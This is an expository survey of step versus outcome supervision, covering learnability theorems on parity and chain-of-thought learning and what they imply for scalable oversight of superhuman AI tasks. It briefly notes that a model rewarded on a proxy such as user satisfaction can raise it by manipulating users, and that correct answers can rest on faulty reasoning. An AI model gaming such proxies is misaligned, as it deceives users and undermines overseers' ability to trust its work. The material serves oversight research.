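# Does step supervision help when overseers cannot decompose the task?

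## Step supervision and the question it raises for overseers

Step supervision, which many papers call process supervision, trains a machine-learning system with feedback on the intermediate steps of its work. Outcome supervision uses feedback that depends only on the final answer or result. The choice between them matters most for language models, because these models usually write out some working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can grade the steps in that working or the final answer.

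A word problem in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference. A man changes his face mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day, and the problem asks how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained only on final answers correctly wrote that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12. Outcome supervision rewards this solution because 12 is correct, but a person marking each line would pass the first and fail the second. Uesato and colleagues chose the example for its bad reasoning, and the error is harmless here. Faulty reasoning behind a correct answer matters more when someone has to rely on that reasoning.

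### Showing the steps and marking the steps

There are two ways to supervise steps. In step demonstration, the supervisor supplies the correct intermediate results for each training example and the model learns to reproduce them. For the mask problem, the training text would be "3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, 6 × 2 = 12 masks in two days." In step judgement, the model writes the steps and the supervisor marks each as good or bad.

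In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had hired labellers mark each line of a model's solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered cases such as a line that is technically valid but subtly misleading. Uesato and colleagues had annotators look for the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a line that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Those annotators could check the model's work against a reference solution, which is easier than judging a line on its own.

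To demonstrate a task, a supervisor has to be able to do it, or at least have a record of how someone else did it, whereas judging only requires recognising a good step. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, base a research programme on a similar assumption, that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They allow exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer may take as much work as finding it. Their assumption is about outcomes, so it does not imply that single steps are also easy to evaluate.

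The two forms also look different on paper. Under outcome supervision, as learning theorists usually set it up, a training example is a pair (x, y), an input and its correct answer. Step demonstration turns the pair into a triple (x, z, y), where z is the full sequence of correct intermediate results. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, prove their results for data of this sort: during training the model sees the true result of every earlier sub-task, and only at test time does it have to go on from its own. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, start from a different object, a record of what a model did:

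(s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …, s_H, a_H, r_H)

Here s is the situation at a given step, a is the step the model took and r is the grade on that step. Under outcome supervision the learner still sees the situations and steps, but it gets only the total of the grades. Neither method shows the model a correct step. The model learns which of its own steps were good, and if it never writes a good one, it can't learn from the grades what a good one looks like. A theorem about learning from z therefore does not automatically apply to learning from r. Much of the argument below depends on this difference, because the best-known mathematical results concern demonstration, while people who supervise advanced AI systems would mostly have to judge steps.

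Both forms take a great deal of labour even on tasks that people understand. According to *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a paper on inspecting multi-stage work, grading every step requires either a human expert to evaluate each step of each attempt or a formal verifier to check each inference.

A decomposition is a division of a task into smaller steps whose results combine into the answer. The mask problem, for example, decomposes into finding the masks per day and then the masks per two days. A chain of thought need not contain a decomposition, because a model can write lines that don't divide the task usefully. Uesato and colleagues also caution that the lines need not match the computation inside the network that produced the answer. A separation is a theorem that a class of tasks is efficiently learnable with one kind of supervision but not with another. Learning is efficient if the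 examples and computing time needed grow no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, such as its square or cube, since exponential growth makes even moderately large problems impractical.

### Overseeing work that people cannot check

An overseer is the person or group responsible for judging what an AI system does. In the theorems, the "supervisor" is whatever supplies the labels, whether a person, a data file or an algorithm. The mathematics does not specify how the supervisor gets the correct steps, but human overseers need some way to get them.

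Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, discuss systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Their example is a group of people without medical training who try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. The model has memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, along with much that is dated or debunked, and the group cannot easily tell which is which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) focuses on training, where the difficulty is giving accurate feedback on tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. Most writers use the term for the problem, but Engels (2025), in *Scaling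 Laws For Scalable Oversight*, uses it for a method, the supervision of stronger AI systems by weaker ones. Researchers have proposed several methods for scalable oversight and tried some of them in limited settings, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using one in production.

Step supervision seems well suited to overseeing long pieces of work, because someone who cannot check the whole may still be able to check one line. The difficulty arises with superhuman tasks, which an AI system can do but no available person can do unaided.

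A task can be superhuman in two ways. On some tasks, people cannot produce the steps but can recognise good ones, as a mathematician may follow a proof she would never have found. This rules out step demonstration but leaves step judgement possible. On other tasks, people cannot even recognise good steps, so neither form of supervision works. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call a task "beyond human scale" when a single person can neither perform it nor understand the information involved well enough to judge an AI system's performance. They suggest economic policy and the security of a large computer network as possible examples.

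Overseers can't always tell which kind of task they are dealing with. Leike and colleagues mention Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in a game of Go. No human would have recommended the move, and it turned the game in the program's favour. An expert marking AlphaGo's moves one at a time might well have marked that one down, but could easily have read the final score.

### The argument in five premises

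Put together, these points suggest a pessimistic argument about step supervision:

1. Some tasks are learnable only with correct steps. No efficient learner masters them from final answers alone.
2. That gain depends on a supervisor who knows a decomposition of the task into easy steps.
3. On superhuman tasks, overseers have no such knowledge.
4. No source of steps other than outcome training remains.
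5. Outcome training can find the steps.

The conclusion is that the separations do not help oversight where it is most needed, and that outcome training is the only route. The first claim depends on premises 1 to 4. It needs premise 4 because overseers who know no decomposition could still benefit from the theorems if something else supplied correct steps. The second claim depends on premises 4 and 5.

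Premise 1 is mathematical, and "What the learnability theorems prove about step labels" tests it. The usual example is subset parity, the task of determining whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. We need to check how widely such results apply. Wies and colleagues, for instance, cover tasks that split into a manageable number of simple sub-tasks, each of which uses the outputs of only a few earlier ones. It is an open question whether running an economy is such a task.

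Premise 2 has support from the theorists themselves. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, write that the existing theory "begins exactly where data curation ends". It assumes a supply of correct steps, all in the style of a single source, from which the next step is easy to learn, so someone must already have divided the task. But "knows a decomposition" could mean that the supervisor can write out every step for every example, can name the sub-tasks without being able to solve them, or can only tell a good step from a bad one. These are very different demands on an overseer. The section "What it means to know a decomposition, and what is lost without it" distinguishes them and covers how much of the gain survives when the supervisor has less than the theorems assume.

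Most people will accept premise 3, perhaps too quickly. It relies on the inference that if nobody can do a task, nobody can divide it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives a counterexample, at least at the top level of division. No person can manage every detail of a large network's security, but a person can split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways these might interact. Premise 3 also conflates the two senses of superhuman. Where people can recognise good steps, overseers lack only the knowledge needed to demonstrate the task. The section "Judging steps that the model proposes" tests the premise in such cases.

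There are still reasons to take premise 3 seriously. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design. Engineers can optimise a layout for power consumption and chip area, which they can measure on the result, but they would need detailed expert knowledge of chip design to supervise the steps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of methods for AI agents, similarly reports that the favourable evidence for step judgement comes mainly from mathematics and code, and that in open-ended agent work there is often no verifiable answer for each step.

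Premise 4 is that no alternative exists, so a single working alternative would refute it. There are two serious candidates. AI systems might divide the task themselves, following the network example, while people supervise only pieces small enough to understand (see "Letting AI systems divide the task"). Or a model might learn to work in steps on tasks that people can decompose, then transfer that skill to tasks that they cannot (see "Training on tasks people can decompose and moving to harder ones").

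Premise 5 concerns a self-found decomposition, meaning intermediate steps that a model arrives at during training without being shown them or graded on them. This is in tension with premise 1. If no efficient learner can master a task from final answers, then outcome training, which uses only final answers, cannot efficiently find the steps for that task. Both premises can be true only if they concern different tasks or different starting points. A separation covers a whole class of tasks, including the hardest, and may leave out what a model knows before training. Real training might involve easier tasks from the class, or start from a model that has already read many worked solutions. The section "When outcome training finds the steps by itself" covers whether either possibility makes premise 5 tenable.

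Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion also requires an outcome that overseers can check and trust. Go and the mask problem both have one. Christiano and colleagues note that economic policy could be judged by several years of growth, but that such feedback is very slow to learn from. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay in favour of supervising processes, lists multi-decade forecasting, governance and AI alignment research as tasks for which outcome data range from expensive to impossible to gather. When outcomes are this slow or difficult to measure, developers tend to use a quick substitute such as reported user satisfaction, which a model can raise by manipulating users. "Whether overseers can rely on outcomes and on the steps found" tests this unlisted premise, along with the hope that people will be able to read the steps a model finds for itself.

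## What the learnability theorems prove about step labels

Premise 1 is that some tasks are learnable only with correct steps. Its best support comes from Wies and colleagues, who proved that a simple neural network can efficiently learn any task in a broad family if its training data include the correct intermediate results. They also proved that, under standard assumptions, some of these tasks cannot be learned efficiently from final answers alone. Earlier theorists had proved only that learning without steps can fail, which left open whether adding the steps would make it succeed.

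All the theorems in this section concern step demonstration. They don't cover step judgement, or outcome rewards on data that already contain good steps (see "Judging steps that the model proposes").

### A network that trains on true earlier steps

Wies and colleagues analysed a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a running internal state. At position t it computes

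h_t = ReLU(W h_{t−1} + A e_{z_t}) and f_t = Bᵀ h_t

Here z_t is the current symbol, e_{z_t} is that symbol written as a vector, h_t is the internal state, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sign of f_t is the network's prediction for the next symbol. Training changes only the matrix W, using stochastic gradient descent, which makes a small correction after each randomly drawn example. The matrices A and B keep their random starting values. This network is far simpler than the transformers behind current language models.

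The sequence consists of the d input bits, then the intermediate results in a fixed order, then the answer. During training, the network builds on the true earlier results, a method called teacher forcing. At test time it has only its own outputs to build on, so one early error could make every later result wrong.

A short lemma limits the damage:

P(wrong final answer at test time) ≤ Σ_t P(wrong at step t, given the true earlier steps)

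To see why, take an input on which the network gets every step right when given the true earlier steps. Its own outputs on that input are the true steps, so it also gets every step right when it works from those outputs. The final answer can be wrong only on inputs where at least one step goes wrong, which happens with probability at most the sum of the steps' error probabilities. If a task has 31 steps and the network gets each one wrong at most 0.03% of the time, the final answer is wrong less than 1% of the time. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, which is tolerable as long as that number is polynomial in the size of the input.

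So it is enough to learn each step separately. Wies and colleagues show what makes a step easy to learn by extending an earlier theorem about recurrent networks. The amount of training needed grows polynomially with the length of the sequence but exponentially with the number of earlier symbols on which a single step depends. A step that combines two earlier symbols therefore remains easy to learn as the sequence gets longer, but for a step that combines 32, the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

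### Subset parity, worked through

Wies and colleagues use a version of subset parity in which the input is d random bits and the hidden subset contains half of the positions. They divide the task along a binary tree. The first step labels are the parities of pairs of hidden positions, the next are the parities of pairs of those pairs, and so on up to the answer.

In an 8-bit example, the hidden subset might be positions 2, 3, 5 and 8. In the input 10110101, those positions hold 0, 1, 0 and 1. Positions 2 and 3 together have odd parity, and so do positions 5 and 8. Two odd numbers add up to an even one, so the answer is "even". Under outcome supervision, the learner gets the input and the word "even". Step demonstration adds the labels "odd" and "odd" for the two pairs.

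A learner with only final answers has 70 candidate subsets to consider, one for each way to choose 4 positions out of 8. A learner with step labels can start with the first label, which depends on one of 28 pairs. The difference is small here, but with 64 bits and a hidden subset of 32, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ candidate subsets and only 2,016 pairs.

The step labels reveal the hidden subset two positions at a time. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong pairs. With 64-bit inputs, the chance that any wrong pair still fits the first label after 20 examples is about 0.2%. The learner then knows two of the 32 hidden positions, and the other 15 labels at the bottom of the tree reveal the remaining 30 in the same way. The labels higher in the tree add no further information. The network in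 the theorem doesn't search through pairs like this, but the count shows how much information the labels contain. Whoever writes them must already know the hidden subset or have access to something that encodes it.

The final answers contain the same information in a less usable form. Each answer rules out about half of the wrong subsets, so 80 examples would almost certainly eliminate all but the right one of the 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets. Finding that subset is hard because a guess with 31 of the 32 positions right predicts the answer no better than a coin toss. Gradient descent improves a guess by small changes, so it gets almost no signal about which changes would help. Wies and colleagues combine their own theorem with an earlier negative result to conclude that gradient descent needs a polynomial number of updates with step labels and an exponential number without them.

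This hardness depends on the training method. When none of the labels is wrong, a different algorithm solves parity easily. Let s_i be 1 if position i belongs to the hidden subset and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives a linear equation:

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s_d x_d = y (mod 2)

Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, recovers the subset from slightly more than d examples in roughly d³ operations. For 64 bits, that is about 260,000 operations, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The method fails when some labels are wrong, and nobody knows an efficient method for that case.

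Wies and colleagues note that the result for gradient methods is also limited, since it applies to full gradient descent, which averages over all the data at each update. Other researchers have shown that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities efficiently from specially constructed starting weights. So parity alone doesn't establish premise 1, which is about every efficient learner.

Wies and colleagues did find a gap between training with and without step labels when networks are trained the usual way. They trained transformers the size of BERT-base, an early language model, on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. The transformers learned the task easily with step labels, but without them had learned nothing at 32 bits after more than 2 million training iterations.

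### From parity to every polynomial-time function

With enough suitable step labels, the simple recurrent network can also learn any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. For each input length, such a function has a polynomial-size circuit of simple logic gates. Wies and colleagues list the gates so that each comes after the ones it depends on, and use every gate's output as a step label. Each label then depends on only a few earlier symbols, so the training theorem applies.

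The negative result now has to cover every polynomial-time learner, including one that uses Gaussian elimination. For this, Wies and colleagues rely on unproven assumptions from either cryptography or complexity theory. In the cryptographic version, the learner faces a function that is quick to compute with a secret key but whose outputs look random to anyone without it. Cryptographers know how to construct such functions, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as most experts believe. If they are, no polynomial-time learner can predict the outputs better than chance from examples. But a learner that sees the output of every gate in a circuit with the key built in can work out what each gate does, because the individual gates are simple.

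Under either assumption, there are tasks that the network learns with step labels, but without them no polynomial-time learner does much better than guessing. This is the strongest evidence for premise 1, and it supports the premise as worded, because the premise is only about some tasks. It is little help in identifying which natural tasks are among them. Cryptographers design ciphers to be unpredictable, and giving medical advice or securing a computer network may be nothing like breaking a cipher. Wies and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear which tasks require decomposition.

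### Fewer steps make harder steps

Wies and colleagues use a number of step labels proportional to d in their parity proof, and leave open whether a constant number could bring a similar advantage. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) gives a way to measure how many step labels are enough.

His learners can be as weak as linear predictors, which compute a weighted sum of the symbols so far and pick the next symbol from the result. A single linear predictor cannot compute even the parity of two bits, but a chain of them can compute anything that a polynomial-time program can, because each output becomes a definite symbol before the next predictor uses it. Linear predictors are also easy to train, so a learner with the right chains of symbols in its training data can learn the whole computation.

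The length complexity of a class of functions is the smallest number T such that, for every function in the class, some predictor of the chosen kind produces the correct answer as its T-th symbol. It measures how many symbols of intermediate work a supervisor has to provide. Malach shows that the length complexity of parity for linear predictors grows only logarithmically with the input length.

Counting is one way to get a chain this short. With a hidden subset of 32 bits, the first symbol records whether the subset contains at least 32 ones. If it does, the later steps subtract 32 from the count. The next five symbols do the same for 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the last one is the parity. Each step compares a weighted sum with a threshold, which a linear predictor can do. A linear predictor cannot compute the parity of a pair in one step, so the tree of pairs would be useless to it. A good decomposition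 therefore has to suit the learner as well as the task, and the steps that seem natural to a person may not suit the learner.

Malach also shows that there is a trade-off between the number of steps and their difficulty. Suppose that each step can compute the parity of up to k bits. The chain gets shorter by a factor of about k, but for gradient-type methods the computation needed to learn a step grows exponentially with k. The counts for 64 bits with a hidden subset of 32 show how steep this is:

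| Bits combined in each step | Labels per example, including the answer | Candidates for the first label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 2,016 |
| 4 | 11 | 635,376 |
| 8 | 5 | about 4.4 billion |
| 16 | 3 | about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| 32 | 1 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The last row is outcome supervision. The row above it represents a supervisor who can divide the task into two halves but no further. That decomposition is correct, but its steps are still far too hard for a gradient-trained learner. The same problem could arise in the network-security example from the previous section, where people can name the top-level parts of a job but may not be able to divide them again.

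### One rule applied many times

Malach allows a different predictor at each step, so the number of examples needed grows with the length of the chain. A language model uses the same weights for every token. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, build this into their framework. (Joshi is also the first author of *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, which came later.)

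The theorems concern a rule f that takes a string and returns the next symbol. Starting from an input x, f is applied T times, and each result is appended to the string before the next application. The last symbol is the answer. In end-to-end learning (outcome supervision), the learner gets the input and the last symbol. In chain-of-thought learning (step demonstration), it gets the input and all T symbols. Both are tested only on the last symbol.

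The number of examples a learner needs depends on how rich the class of possible rules is, and Joshi and colleagues use three measures of richness. The simplest is the number of rules in the class. The VC dimension, v, is the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. The Littlestone dimension, L, is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time. Leaving out factors for accuracy and confidence, their results are:

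| Assumption about the class of rules | Examples needed with final answers only | Examples needed with all T steps |
|---|---|---|
| It contains N rules | log N | log N |
| It has VC dimension v | v × T | v × log T |
| It has Littlestone dimension L | L × log T | L × log T |

These are the best general guarantees in each case, up to factors of log T. Individual classes can be easier.

The difference in the middle row comes from the number of strings the learner has to consider. With all the steps, m examples contain m × T partial strings, each with a known next symbol, so the learner faces an ordinary prediction problem. Without the steps, each input could have continued in up to 2^T ways, and the learner has to allow for all of them. The number of examples needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of strings, which gives log T with the steps and T without them.

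In the top row, step labels don't reduce the number of examples required by the general guarantee. With a million possible rules, log N is about 20 (in base 2) under either kind of supervision, however long the chain.

Step labels change the computational problem. When the learner has all the steps, it only needs to find a rule that gives the correct next symbol for each string in the training data. If finding such a rule is computationally easy for single steps, it is also easy for whole chains. Without the steps, the learner has to find a rule that generates steps leading to the right answers, with no examples of those steps.

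Joshi and colleagues show the difference with linear thresholds, rules that take a weighted sum of the last d bits and output 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. There are at most about 2^(d²) distinct rules, so a number of examples proportional to d² is enough, with or without steps. A learner that sees the steps can find a suitable rule in polynomial time by linear programming. No polynomial-time learner can do the same from the answers alone, assuming that certain shallow circuits are hard to learn, which follows from the security of RSA encryption, among other things.

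Joshi and colleagues prove the negative part by showing that a single threshold rule, applied repeatedly, can imitate any of those circuits. An efficient learner for the repeated rule would therefore learn the circuits too. They suggest that this computational gap may be the biggest advantage of training on chains of thought.

### Gaps in data and gaps in computation

Work from 2026 separates the two kinds of gap much more clearly. In a statistical gap, a learner without steps needs more examples, even with unlimited computing power. In a computational gap, the examples may be sufficient, but no efficient algorithm can use them. Overseers can close a moderate statistical gap by collecting more outcomes, but more outcomes of the same kind do not close a computational gap.

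*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) settled most of the statistical question. For any class of binary rules with finite VC dimension, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on T when the learner sees all the steps. When the learner sees only final answers, the number can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear in T, depending on the class.

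One construction shows how step labels can help so much. Each rule in the class has a secret infinite string of bits. If the input matches the start of the secret string, the rule outputs the next bit, and otherwise it outputs 0. Suppose the secret string starts with T zeros and each input is a run of 1 to T zeros. After T steps on a run of i zeros, the final answer is bit i + T of the string. Each final answer therefore gives the learner only one new bit, so a learner that sees only final answers may need about T different inputs. A full chain contains every bit up to that point, so a learner that has seen the chain for one input can also answer every shorter input.

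Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, sharpened the result for learners with steps. For binary symbols, the number of examples they need is, up to a constant factor,

(v + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the allowed error rate and δ is the allowed chance that training fails. This is the same as for predicting a single symbol. Their method trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote on each symbol. According to Altabaa and colleagues, Li had already reached the optimal number of examples earlier in 2026, with an algorithm too slow to run.

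These savings are real but limited, because without steps the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to T. A task with a chain of 10,000 steps might need thousands of times more examples from final answers alone, which could be very expensive, but a learner with enough computing power could still learn it. The same is true of the hard functions of Wies and colleagues. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a polynomial number of input-output examples is enough to pin down any polynomial-time function of a given running time. The learner lacks only an efficient way to find that function.

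Research on online learning, where examples arrive one at a time and an adversary may choose them, separates the two gaps even more clearly. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, count the mistakes a learner makes before it learns the rule. A learner that sees the full chain after each prediction makes at most L mistakes, however long the chain is. If it sees only the answer, the number of mistakes can grow with the chain's length, but at most logarithmically.

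For linear thresholds, the best possible learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to d² with or without the steps, so the steps do not reduce the data needed and their only advantage is computational. Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time learner exists with the steps and, under the same assumption about shallow circuits, that none exists without them.

The data gaps found so far are modest, but those results assume a deterministic rule. Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random. Doron-Arad and colleagues construct a class of only two random rules for which predicting the next symbol directly is easy. When a learner sees only the final symbol after T steps, however, its excess mistakes can grow exponentially with T. This construction is a worst case and may not resemble any real model, but it shows that the earlier bounds on data do not always hold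 for random generation.

### Who supplies the correct steps

The computational gaps support premise 1, though they rest on unproven assumptions and on tasks chosen to be hard. But each theorem assumes a supply of correct steps, and its measure of efficiency leaves out the work of obtaining them.

In Wies and colleagues' work, the labels are the outputs of the gates in a circuit that computes the target function. To produce them, a supervisor needs the circuit, which amounts to a working program for the task, and has to run it on every training input. In the framework of Joshi and colleagues, which Hanneke and colleagues and Altabaa and colleagues also use, the unknown rule generates the training chains, so the learner is copying a source that already performs the task without error. In the online version, the adversary has to reveal the correct chain after every round. Traces from several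 sources with different styles fall outside this basic setting, as do unsupervised scratchpads, and the next section covers both.

Malach proves that a suitable dataset exists for every efficiently computable function, but his proof obtains it from a predictor that already simulates the target program. He is the most explicit about this problem, warning that acquiring such long sequences "might be costly, or even impossible". In his own experiment, he trained a simple network to multiply two four-digit numbers, using sequences that spell out the usual multiplication method. These sequences are easy to produce because people already know the method, so a short program can print as many correct ones as the training requires. The network got 96.9% of the products exactly right, against a reported 5.3% for the much larger GPT-4.

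Hanneke and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed is independent of T, the length of the chain, but each example still contains T correct symbols. A thousand examples with 10,000 steps each would contain 10 million step labels, and the theorems assume that every one is correct. If an expert has to write them, the cost of labelling still grows in proportion to T.

A deeper difficulty in applying the separations to oversight is that, on a superhuman task, the overseers may be missing the same information as the learner. In the parity and cipher examples, the task is hard because the learner doesn't know a secret, and the step labels help because they come from a supervisor who does.

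## What it means to know a decomposition, and what is lost without it

According to premise 2, step supervision helps only if the supervisor knows a decomposition of the task into easy steps. "Knows" could mean several things here. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, give an example that helps to separate them. The task is to say whether a person counts as a taxpayer's dependent, and they divide a simplified version of the US rule into seven lines:

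1. The taxpayer provides more than half of the person's support, and the person did not file a joint tax return.
2. The person is the taxpayer's child or parent.
3. The person is under 19 or in college.
4. The person's income is below $1,900, and line 2 is true.
5. The person is the taxpayer's child, and line 3 is true.
6. Line 4 or line 5 is true.
7. Line 1 and line 6 are both true.

Each line joins two facts with "and" or "or", and line 7 is the answer. Someone who supervises a learner on this task might know any of five things:

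- that a short decomposition exists, so that a manageable number of easy steps leads to the answer
- the outline, meaning which sub-questions the decomposition contains and in what order
- the step results, meaning the correct answer to every sub-question for every person in the training data
- how to check a step, such as a claim that a certain person is in college
- that the steps add up, so that anyone who gets all of them right also gets the right final answer

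A supervisor can have some of these without the others. A clerk with a blank copy of the form has the outline but knows nothing about the people. A college registrar can check one of the facts in line 3 without ever having seen the form. If the form leaves out the question about joint returns, a careful person can fill in every line correctly and still get the answer wrong. Similarly, in the network-security example, a team may correctly find that the servers and routers are safe while an attacker gets in through an employee's laptop.

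Knowing that a superhuman task has a decomposition is easy. By definition, an AI system can already do the task, and the additions and multiplications it performs are a decomposition of it. There may be billions of them, and they would mean nothing to a person. So when people say that nobody can decompose a task, they usually mean that nobody has the outline or the step results.

The theorems in the previous section require that the step results combine to give the final answer and that each step be small enough for the learner to learn. They don't require anyone to understand the steps. A sealed machine that printed the output of every gate in a circuit would be a good supervisor, even if no person could explain the printout.

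### Answers without methods, and methods without small steps

A bank knows which of its past borrowers repaid their loans, but it may not know how to predict repayment from an application. In that case it can provide only outcome supervision, so the theorems about step demonstration don't help it.

Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97, and can produce unlimited training examples for factorisation by multiplying primes together. This gives an overseer correct answers and a perfect check on the final result, but not the steps that lead from 8,051 to 83. For numbers with hundreds of digits, no known method would let an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time, so it is an open question whether a short decomposition exists.

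She could still check some steps if a model proposed them. She could easily confirm that 8,051 = 90² − 7², which immediately gives the factors 90 − 7 and 90 + 7. She could just as easily confirm that 11 does not divide 8,051, but that fact is almost useless for finding the factors. Checking a step can therefore mean judging whether it is true or whether it makes progress, and judging progress is often much harder (see "Judging steps that the model proposes").

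An expert can know all five things and still fail to teach the task. Suppose a tax adviser works out lines 2 to 6 in his head and writes down only lines 1 and 7. His steps are correct and they add up. But a learner that only considers ways to join two facts will never find line 7, however easy that step is for the adviser, because line 6 is missing. The supervisor in the previous section who can split a parity task only into halves has the same problem.

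Whether a step is easy also depends on how the learner works. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) identified a condition under which a learning algorithm can be adapted to cope with wrong labels. Algorithms meeting this condition could learn practically every class of concepts that had a known efficient learner, with parity as a notable exception. The step labels for parity in the previous section helped gradient descent enormously, but Gaussian elimination did not need them, so "a decomposition into easy steps" has a fixed meaning only for a specified learner.

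### Teaching one sub-question at a time

The idea behind the recent theorems is almost forty years old, and Joshi and colleagues credit it to Rivest and Sloan. Rivest and Sloan started from the result that no efficient learner can learn every small logical formula from labelled examples if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse) exist. They then asked how a helpful teacher could get around this.

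One option is to label every training example with the results of all the lines, as the later theorems assume. The teacher then doesn't need to put the lines in the right order, because the learner can work out from the data which lines depend on which. Rivest and Sloan call this method easy but trivial. For every person in the training data, someone would have to tell the learner whether the person was in college, whether they were a relative, and so on.

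In their own method, the teacher gives less help with each example. The teacher divides the course into lessons, one for each line. In the lesson on line 2, the learner sees random people, each labeled only with whether line 2 is true of them. When the learner is ready, it asks for the next lesson, and the teacher never returns to line 2. The teacher now needs the outline in the right order, but answers only one sub-question about each person.

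Later lines build on earlier ones. In the lesson on line 4, the learner needs to know whether line 2 is true of each person, but it has only its own, possibly mistaken, version of line 2. Rivest and Sloan solve this problem by having the learner keep every candidate rule that fits the examples it has seen. If all the remaining candidates for line 2 give the same answer for a person, that answer must be right, because the true rule is always among them. Otherwise, the learner skips that person. The list of candidates stays manageable because each line joins only two facts. For line 7, there are about 650 possible combinations of the seven original facts, the six earlier lines and their negations. The method works just as well for other kinds of step, as long as the number of candidates is polynomial.

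The finished program outputs "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Its yes and no answers are never wrong, and with high probability it outputs "I don't know" for only a small fraction of people. In one of Rivest and Sloan's examples, it might output "I don't know" for an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died. The learner can also identify which line caused the uncertainty, so it could ask the teacher for more help with only that line.

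This matters for premise 2 because it shows that nobody has to write out a complete solution to any example. Different people could teach different lessons, and recorded outcomes could supply the labels for the last one. A group could therefore supervise a task that none of its members can do alone. Someone would still need the outline, and the later lessons are hard to teach. The correct label for line 6 depends on almost everything before it, so its teacher needs either colleagues' results or an independent way to tell whether line 6 is true.

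### When nobody supervises the scratchpad

A supervisor without an outline might give the model a scratchpad, which is space to write intermediate results, and hope that training on final answers teaches the model to use it well. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied whether this can work for transformers that start from random weights in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*

They measure the difficulty of a task by its globality degree. Roughly, this is the number of input tokens that a learner has to look at together before it gets any useful hint about the answer. For an input X of n tokens with answer Y, it is the size of the smallest set of positions S for which

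I(X[S], P̂_X ; Y) ≥ 1/n^c for some constant c

Here X[S] means the tokens at those positions, and P̂_X records how often each token occurs in the whole input. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The threshold on the right is low, but it is far above the exponentially small amounts of information that no efficient learner could detect.

The definition includes the token counts because they make some tasks easy. For example, the parity of all the input bits depends on every bit, but it can be computed from the number of 1s alone. The counts don't help when the task is to compute the parity of a hidden subset of 32 bits out of 64. Any 31 of those bits give no information about the answer, so the globality degree is 32.

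Abbe and colleagues also designed a test called the cycle task. The input is a list of one-way links between 2n points, together with two of the points, and the model has to say whether a path connects those two. In half the examples, the links form a single loop with the two points on opposite sides. In the other half, they form two separate loops with one of the two points on each. For example, the model might be given the links a→x, n→y, q→a, t→n, y→t and x→q and asked whether a leads to t. Following the links from a gives x, then q, then a again, so the answer is no.

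The cycle task rules out shortcuts such as counting a point's links, because every point has one link in and one link out. On random graphs with 24 points and 24 links, by contrast, a transformer got more than 80% of the answers right after about 2,000 training iterations, apparently by using such clues. In the cycle task, any n − 1 links look the same whether there is one loop or two, so the globality degree is at least n. When Abbe and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on the task without a scratchpad, the number of iterations needed grew roughly exponentially with n. Their 10-million-parameter model failed to learn the task within 100,000 iterations once n reached 7.

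**The theorem.** Abbe and colleagues prove that an unsupervised scratchpad does not help on a variant of the cycle task. The variant is equivalent to a game with three cups. The input lists n shuffles of the cups, and the question is whether every cup ends up where it started. (In every example, either all three cups are back in place or none of them is.) Suppose that someone trains a transformer of polynomial size, with a scratchpad of polynomial length, on final answers alone. After any polynomial number of updates, it still does no better than a model that ignores the input, apart from a negligible difference. The proof makes these assumptions:

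- The network's weights, and the vectors that mark each token's position, start as independent random numbers from a normal distribution.
- Every position in the input can attend to every other position. Most language models instead use causal masking, which lets a token attend only to earlier ones.
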